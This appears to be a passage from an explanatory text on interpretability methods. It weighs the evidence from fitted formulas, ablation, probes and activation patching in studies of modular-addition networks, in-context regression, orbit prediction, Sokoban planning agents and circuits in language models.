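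They then fitted formulas to the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the values from the formulas raised the loss (the error that training reduces) by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

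Ablation supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

These results are strong evidence that the network's answers depend on waves at five frequencies. They are weaker evidence about how the network computes a + b, because any procedure that ends in the same kind of wave could pass the ablation test.

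### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a second procedure of this kind. They called it the Pizza and the rotation algorithm the Clock.

The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer, 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line through the centre but further out. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. To score the answers, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. ReLU neurons can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

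The two procedures give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26 instead of 1. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, it is 0. Every opposite pair has the centre as its midpoint, so the Pizza can't distinguish their sums. With a prime modulus no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

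Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs the same weight.

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with ordinary attention | Network with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Low | Close to 100% | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

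Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's vector affects the scores in the same way as an identical change to b's vector. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the effects are the same. The Clock algorithm multiplies parts of one vector by parts of the other, so the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, and the two effects generally differ.

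Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as expected from the extra factor in the Pizza algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the network with fixed attention, keeping one circle in its embedding at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula 75%. A formula can therefore explain most of the variance and still describe the wrong procedure.

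They next trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. Pizzas were more common when the attention was mostly fixed and Clocks when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards ordinary attention. Their explanation is that attention can multiply the two inputs, as the Clock requires, while the other layers can easily compute absolute values, and extra width strengthens those layers more. The architecture affects which algorithm is more likely but doesn't determine it, since after several tries they found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully ordinary attention.

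A single network can also contain several copies of a procedure. The network with fixed attention had three main Pizzas, each with its own circle. None was reliable alone, and accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in the embedding. The network also had three companion circles, where pairs that were nearly opposite on the main circles were close together. The companions alone reached only 16.7% accuracy, and the network was still 99.7% accurate without them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks near the boundary run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

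Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks they trained out of their comparison. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% met their criterion for a circular embedding. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they did not analyse in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The criterion may explain part of the discrepancy, because it requires each of the embedding's four main axes to follow a single frequency. A network that mixed two frequencies on one axis would fail it, even if it used the same algorithm as a network that passed.

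### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, subject to a few conditions. The rearrangements of five objects also form a group, where combining two means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn a generalised form of the rotation algorithm for all groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives each candidate c the score

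trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In modular addition the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's.

The formula fitted some groups much better than others. It explained 95% to 99% of the output variance in eight runs on modular addition, but 46% to 68% in three runs on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon and 59% in one run on rearrangements of five objects.

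Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, equal-sized classes that a group can be divided into. For example, all the rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to the fifth place form one coset. If b moves the first object to the third place, and a then moves whatever is in the third place to the fifth, the combined rearrangement must belong to this coset, which leaves 24 of the 120 candidates. A few more checks of this kind identify the answer.

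The two explanations are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. We can write the statement "the first object goes to the fifth place" exactly as a constant plus a weighted sum of matrix entries from the "standard" representation, one of the two that Chughtai and colleagues found in their run on five objects. A network that used only coset checks would therefore show strong traces of the standard representation, even though it never multiplied matrices.

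Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested explanations by how much accuracy each could guarantee through a compact proof. They described a third structure, the ρ-set circuit, in which the weights contain a set of vectors that each matrix ρ(g) permutes. The group elements that send one vector to another form a coset, so the circuit combines parts of both earlier explanations. It supported useful guarantees for many of the networks. The earlier explanations alone did not, because they described real regularities in the networks but left out too much to account for the accuracy.

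### One abstract algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the known solutions to modular addition are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, we can use remainders to add 10 and 3 on a clock face. Divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer has remainder 1 and must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Divided by 4, they leave remainders of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Dividing 5 by 4 leaves 1, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

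A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron with one frequency is still active for a particular set of numbers, those on one arc of its circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Neurons with another frequency pick out a different set that also contains the answer. Adding the neurons' contributions has much the same effect as looking for the number common to all the sets.

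This account predicts more than correct answers. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with their main settings used three to five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found the predicted logarithmic growth across many moduli. With a modulus of 66, which unlike 113 is not prime, their networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

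Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding are an exception, because they use every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces this number so much.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how this exceptional type works. With a modulus of 23, each of the 512 neurons in their network had one frequency, and together they covered all 11. The neurons with the same frequency respond to different parts of the circle. Each one gives a noisy signal, but the errors cancel when the network adds the signals up, as in a majority vote. He, Wang and colleagues use neurons that square their input in most of their theory. If we average such neurons over evenly spaced positions on the circle, the score is

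cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza formula with a square instead of the absolute value. The majority vote and the Pizza are therefore closely related descriptions.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They examined the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network, both trained by Zhong and colleagues. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs for all pairs of numbers would form a circle. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the Pizza, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each of four types and found that the inputs that activated neurons most strongly followed similar patterns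 under fixed and ordinary attention.

There were still small but statistically significant differences between those two types on this measure, and much larger ones on gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded partly to the angle of a + b, which means that attention had done some of the Clock's multiplication. The evidence counts against a pure Clock in the networks examined, but it does not rule out a mixture dominated by the Pizza.

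Part of the dispute is therefore factual, and this kind of measurement can settle it. The rest depends on how finely we describe an algorithm, as Sun and Toneva found when they compared interpretations across networks. The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm if we describe it as "use several frequencies to pick out overlapping sets of candidates", but different algorithms if the description includes the order of multiplying and adding.

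Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all their networks as computing the same map, which takes a pair of points on circles to a single point on a circle. Once numbers are represented as points on circles, this is close to a restatement of modular addition, so we learn little from it about the steps the networks take.

The finer distinction is still useful. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network with fixed attention failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on that difference. We could not predict this contrast from the abstract algorithm alone.

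### Other procedures in the same network

The clearest evidence that two procedures can coexist comes from the training of the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but took about 10,000 to reach nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked both procedures through this delay by removing the five frequencies from the outputs and measuring the loss on the training pairs. At first the removal raised the loss only slightly, because the network relied on memorised answers. The effect grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although the network's performance with the frequencies intact hardly changed. The rotation algorithm was forming alongside the memorised answers. By the end of this period it was largely in place, but the network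 still did badly on new pairs because the memorised answers interfered.

Someone who examined the network at that point could have found a correct algorithm and wrongly concluded that the network would add correctly. Finding the algorithm would not have ruled out a second procedure, even one that made most answers to new questions wrong.

Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, later removed the memorised part. Without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation that the two circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on fewer examples.

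We can rule out much more in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations from which the output weights read the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss became worse than that of a network that gives every answer the same probability. This is good evidence that no separate procedure in the neurons produces the right answers through other directions. Researchers could skip this test if they were satisfied that the known algorithm fit the network well.

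The removal test can't rule out a second procedure that uses the same ten directions. For example, a Clock and a Pizza with the same frequency could share them. The test also can't detect computations that hardly affect the answer, such as those on the companion circles in the trained Pizza network.

### Other training runs and architectures

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other random starting points. All four networks learned the rotation algorithm, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. An intervention designed for frequency 14 in one network may therefore have no effect in another.

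He, Wang and colleagues explain the variation by a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. All frequencies are present at the start of training, and the one that comes to dominate tends to have the largest initial size and the best-aligned input and output waves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as open the corresponding problem for groups in general, that of explaining which representations a training run will select.

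The general algorithm is more consistent across training runs than the frequencies are, though not perfectly so. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some variant of it. But in one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the outputs. Zhong and colleagues also found many non-circular networks, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that every network uses the same algorithm.

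A proof that training always leads to such an algorithm would make the inference safer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves can be a good way to do modular addition even if training doesn't always find them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) provides a proof for certain networks, but they are trained on every pair, in two artificial stages, so the proof doesn't cover a network that has to generalise from 30% of the pairs.

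The evidence for inferring one architecture's algorithm from another's is weaker, because even a small change to the architecture can alter the procedure. If the network joins the two input vectors end to end instead of adding them, the neurons' inputs form a torus (a doughnut-like surface) in four-dimensional space instead of a flat disc. Holding the attention fixed changes the balance between Clock and Pizza, and removing the trained embedding can increase the number of frequencies from a handful to dozens. The architectures share only a coarse description, in which neurons respond to waves and the network combines several frequencies to find the answer.

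### From tested inputs to all inputs

We can run the modular addition network on all 12,769 input pairs, so we don't have to infer what it does on untested inputs. We can't do this for a language model, which is why it matters whether we could have predicted the network's outputs from the algorithm alone.

A formula that closely fits a network's outputs does not prove that the network adds every pair of numbers correctly. One pair is less than 0.01% of the total, so a formula that explains 95% of the variance could easily miss a pair that the network gets wrong. The idealised algorithm never makes a mistake, but some networks that approximately match it do. Nanda and colleagues trained several networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and those with the mildest dropout were right on about 99.6% of the test pairs.

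Knowing the algorithm does help when two networks perform equally well on the training data. Halfway through grokking, a network answers its training pairs as accurately as it does at the end, so we can't tell from those answers how it will handle new pairs. Evidence of the rotation algorithm gives us a reason to expect that the network can generalise. To conclude that it will answer every pair correctly, we also need a limit on how much the rest of the network can change the scores. A compact proof has to establish this limit.

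## Evidence from behaviour and from reading activations

When a network is too large to test on every input, researchers can still compare its outputs with those of candidate algorithms and try to predict some property from its activations. Neither method requires changing anything inside the network.

### Regression from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison". To find out how this in-context learning works, researchers have trained small transformers on linear regression, which has several well-understood solutions. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, such as y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and ends with a new input. The coefficients (here 2 and 3) differ from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer them from the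 examples.

One proposal is that the network learns to run a small gradient descent within a single forward pass, separate from the gradient descent usually used to train it. It starts with coefficients of zero and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. Another proposal is a second-order method, such as Newton's, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps. A third is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients by an amount λ and becomes ordinary least squares when λ is 0. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), least squares is natural if there are enough examples and no noise, ridge regression if there is noise, and gradient descent if computation is limited.

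Let X be the table of example inputs, y the list of outputs, w the coefficients, and S the matrix XᵀX. Prompts A and B both follow the rule above. Prompt A contains (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3. Prompt B contains (10, 0) → 20 and (0, 1) → 3. Both end with the new input (1, 1), for which the right answer is 5.

| Method | Calculation | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | w = S⁻¹Xᵀy | 5 | 5 |
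| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy | 2.5 | 3.48 |
| Gradient descent, 12 steps | w ← w − a(Sw − Xᵀy) | 5 | 2.34 |
| Newton's method, 12 steps | M ← 2M − MSM, then w = MXᵀy | 5 | 5.00 |

The step size a is 1 for prompt A and 0.01 for prompt B. The matrix M is a running estimate of the inverse of S and starts as aI, where I is the identity matrix.

On prompt A, we can't distinguish gradient descent, Newton's method and least squares by their answers. On prompt B, gradient descent has to take small steps because the first input is large. With a step size above 0.02, the first coefficient would swing further from 2 with each step. With a step size of 0.01, the second coefficient gets only 1% closer to 3 with each step. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the error at each step, so 12 of its steps reduce the error as much as 4,096 steps of gradient descent.

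The case for gradient descent began with the observation that an attention head can make the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. One step from zero gives the coefficients aΣyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is aΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x). An attention head can compute this sum by using the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query and the outputs as values, provided that it doesn't convert the scores into fractions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), then trained a single layer of this kind. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that make no difference, so the evidence for this one layer goes beyond behaviour.

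Ordinary transformers with more layers behave differently. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tested them on problems with eight coefficients. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers were most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the outputs were noisy, large networks followed ridge regression with the statistically best λ for that amount of noise. These comparisons show which function a network computes, but not how a deep network gets to the least-squares answer, because both gradient descent and Newton's method reach it if they run for long enough.

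In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues examined how a 12-layer transformer's answer develops from layer to layer. They trained a separate output layer for each layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and compared the 12 predictions with the steps of each method. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. On prompts with the same 100-to-1 imbalance as prompt B, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still did as well as 21 steps of Newton's method.

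This is strong evidence against one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but it doesn't establish that the network uses Newton's method, because another method that uses curvature fitted about as well. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one step per layer, with eight layers for setup and readout. The trained layers progressed about three times as fast, so the trained network can't simply be following that construction.

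*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one step of gradient descent "still-debated". Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a network runs gradient descent. For example, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a small trained network whose average error is close to that of four steps of gradient descent, but the network seems too small to run four steps using the known construction. A related paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gives weights that let a network of this size calculate an approximate least-squares answer directly.

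### Tests on pretrained language models

All these networks were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether gradient descent also explains in-context learning in LLaMa-7B, a language model that Meta trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa the same eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, though not with every method that takes the examples one at a time. They also found that fine-tuning language models on the examples (continuing their training) changed the outputs differently from putting the examples in the prompt. They concluded that the equivalence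 remains an open hypothesis.

Some newer tests measure only how accurate the predictions are. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini clearly beat a naive benchmark on linear data after 10 or 20 examples, as many algorithms could. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) is more informative about the procedure. It compared five language models, which were also given the variables' names, with three standard machine-learning methods on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, the typical language model explained more of the variance than the typical standard method on 19 of the datasets. With 100 examples, it did so on only 10. None of the methods in the table above can use a variable's name, so the language models' lead with five examples suggests that they combine the examples with knowledge from pretraining. Their accuracy with 100 examples doesn't show whether they still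 do.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws both predict planetary orbits accurately, but only Newton's laws describe the forces behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences, and its predictions of positions in new solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variance. They then fine-tuned it on related tasks and examined how it generalised.

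In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. These results show that the network failed to apply Newton's law, but not that it contained five separate laws, because a formula search returns something even when the predictions are mostly error.

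A broader test used 100 artificial tasks, each a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network relied on these quantities, it should have generalised similarly from similar states. But its predictions often differed when the states were similar, and it often made much the same predictions for very different states.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to output the board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but had the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks seemed to track enough of the position to predict a legal move, which was all that training required.

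Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the tests measure what a network readily learns next, which may differ from what it was already computing. The orbit network might have computed something like a force in a form that further training didn't make use of.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear prediction from these vectors explained only about 86% of the variance in the true coordinates.

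Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from networks that used 100 positions, but the force less well. The reverse was true of networks that used only two. They call the first kind Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits better, so someone who chose the network with the best predictions would have chosen one from which the force could be read less well.

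A network given only two positions plausibly computes the force, because two positions give only a straight-line continuation and the correction needed is roughly proportional to the force. But Liu and colleagues' only evidence came from linear probes, which can't show which quantities a network uses.

### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activation vector h from one layer, along with the true value of some property. They then fit the probe, often a linear model that predicts w·h + b, to these pairs and test it on new inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

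An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂, and the network's output is 2x₁. A linear probe can read x₂ perfectly, although x₂ has no effect on the output. It can also read x₁ + x₂, a sum that the network never calculates. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues point out that if we can read several descriptions of a game board from the activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses.

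A powerful enough probe may also calculate the property itself, because in many cases the raw input is enough to determine it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising them, because they have nothing to do with language. If it learns them almost as well as it learns parts of speech, for example, researchers can learn little about the network from its score on parts of speech. Alignment maps have the same problem.

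Another control is to probe a network that doesn't need the property. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to read Xᵀy and the least-squares coefficients from transformers they had trained to do regression. Xᵀy became readable at around layer 7 and the coefficients at around layer 12. They also trained a transformer on prompts in which every coefficient was always 1, so there was nothing to infer from the examples. Probes recovered Xᵀy from this network significantly less well.

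The comparison makes it likely that the original network computes Xᵀy or something close to it. But Xᵀy appears in the formulas for gradient descent, Newton's method and ridge regression, so we can't tell from it which of them the network runs. A better target would be a quantity that appears in only one of the methods, such as Newton's estimate of the inverse of S. Even then, we would need an intervention to find out whether the network uses it.

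### Planning in an agent trained without a model

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns to choose actions that lead to reward. A model-based agent has a component that predicts how its surroundings will change, so it can evaluate actions before taking them. Model-free agents have no such component, but they may still be able to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network performs three rounds of computation before every move, and its layers store a grid of activations that corresponds to the board. Agents of this type solve more puzzles if they have to wait before moving. This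 suggests planning, but complicated rules of thumb could also produce it.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the readings became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from computation inside the network.

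The readings predicted what the agent would do, but they might have been a by-product of a decision it reached in some other way. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the activations. At squares on the short route they added the probe direction for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the one for the agent's direction of travel. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

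| Route altered | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's path | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random directions sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, but the difference is large. This difference shows that the activations influence the agent's route, which the probes alone could not establish.

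Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence is weakest for evaluation, where they rely mainly on examples in which the network first marked out a direct but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network, also trained by a model-free method, and found a mechanism that could explain such corrections. The network stores future pushes in particular groups of activations, and the weights between these groups extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another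 route can form. The weights also encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

The two studies provide evidence of planning in the sense of building a route, revising it when it is blocked, and following it. MuZero, a model-based game player, instead searches through possible sequences of moves in an explicit model and chooses by their predicted results. Sokoban also suits a network whose activations form a grid, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

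### Arguments from training

"Model-free" describes the training algorithm, so it doesn't settle what algorithm the network learns. Arguments of the form "it was only trained to do X, so it cannot be doing Y" are weak for the same reason. Training rewarded the Sokoban agent only for success in the game, yet the agent learned to plan routes. The regression transformers were trained only to predict the next output, but the deeper ones learned to fit coefficients to data they had never seen. In both cases, Y was useful for X and the architecture allowed it. Training a language model to predict the next word therefore doesn't show that it can't plan, though these examples don't show that it does.

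The opposite argument, that a network that predicts X must be doing Y because Y best explains X, is no safer. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, which explains them.

To show that a network can't do something, we need a limit set by its architecture, such as the bound on what one forward pass can compute, or by its particular weights. Knowing how a network was trained can still support weaker predictions. Ku and colleagues describe one such prediction by McCoy and colleagues. Because language models are trained to predict text, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where its likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The training objective helped predict where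 GPT-4 would make mistakes, but not which procedure it used to decode the messages.

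## Evidence from interventions on language models

Bush and colleagues had to change the Sokoban agent's activations to find out whether it used the routes they had decoded with probes. Researchers test language models in the same way, by ablating or patching attention heads, neurons or the connections between them. Most claims that a language model contains a particular circuit depend on such experiments.

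### Breaking a run and repairing it

To patch a model on the indirect-object task, researchers start with a clean prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the milk to". They pair it with a corrupted prompt that lacks the clue that the answer is "Anna", for example by changing the second "Ben" to "Carl".

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two directions. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree, as we can see by supposing that two heads carry the clue:

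| How the answer depends on the heads | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer stays right | The answer becomes right |
| Both heads are necessary | The answer becomes wrong | The answer stays wrong |

Corrupting one head at a time would miss both heads in the top row, and restoring one head at a time would miss both in the bottom row. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, so a component that keeps the model writing English would have no effect in either test.

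### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from this task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, picks "Anna" over "Ben". They identified 26 heads and sorted them into seven groups. Five of the groups carry out three steps:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "Ben" has occurred before. Previous-token heads and induction heads, working together, detect the same thing by another route.
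- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score as the next word.

The sixth group, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the name it attends to. The seventh group, the backup name movers, does little unless the ordinary name movers are missing.

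Wang and colleagues judged the circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They tested faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from other prompts. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, so removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. In a minimal circuit, every head matters, if only after some set of other heads is removed. The circuit was largely faithful, but it was not fully complete, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model quite differently.

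Later researchers found that the circuit also depends on the inputs. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary prompts. In 2026, Franco and colleagues found that a single name-mover head can carry different internal signals depending on the sentence template while keeping its general role.

### Self-repair

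When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, they were surprised to find that mostly inactive backup heads took over and the model could still do the task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a broader version of this behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. When they ablated an important attention head or a whole layer, another component often made up for part of the loss.

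Self-repair can make ablation results misleading. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to the score for "Anna", and a backup head adds 3 points only when the name mover is inactive. Ablating either head alone leaves the score unchanged, even though the name mover supplied all 3 points in the ordinary run and the backup head supplied none. We can distinguish the two by measuring what each head contributes in the ordinary run, or by ablating both at once.

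Ablating a component can also leave the model's answer unchanged even when no other component compensates. If two heads each add 3 points to the right answer's score, and it needs only 2 of those points to win, the model can lose either head and still answer correctly. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component contributes nothing.

Self-repair also makes it harder to tell whether a network runs a second procedure alongside a known one. If the network still performs the task after we ablate the known circuit, the second procedure may have been running all along, or it may have started only because of the ablation.

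### The Lion King neurons

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration on a smaller scale than whole heads. Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was still 91%.

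The random neurons are a reasonable control, and the experiment shows that the group affects the answer. It doesn't show that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, notes that Goodfire also didn't report how it chose the group's size or what it replaced the removed activations with. Yavuz examined these questions in smaller models with newly selected neurons, but didn't test Goodfire's own group.

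The first experiment shows how much the replacement matters. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin (the right letter's score minus the wrong letter's) and selected 12 neurons whose removal reduced it.

| Activations of the 12 neurons replaced with | Median change in the answer margin |
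|---|---|
| Zeros | −27% |
| Values from other capital questions | Between −1% and +1% |

Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected group also passed other common checks. Zeroing it lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and the margin fell by 24% on ten new questions. The effects of the individual neurons were almost perfectly additive.

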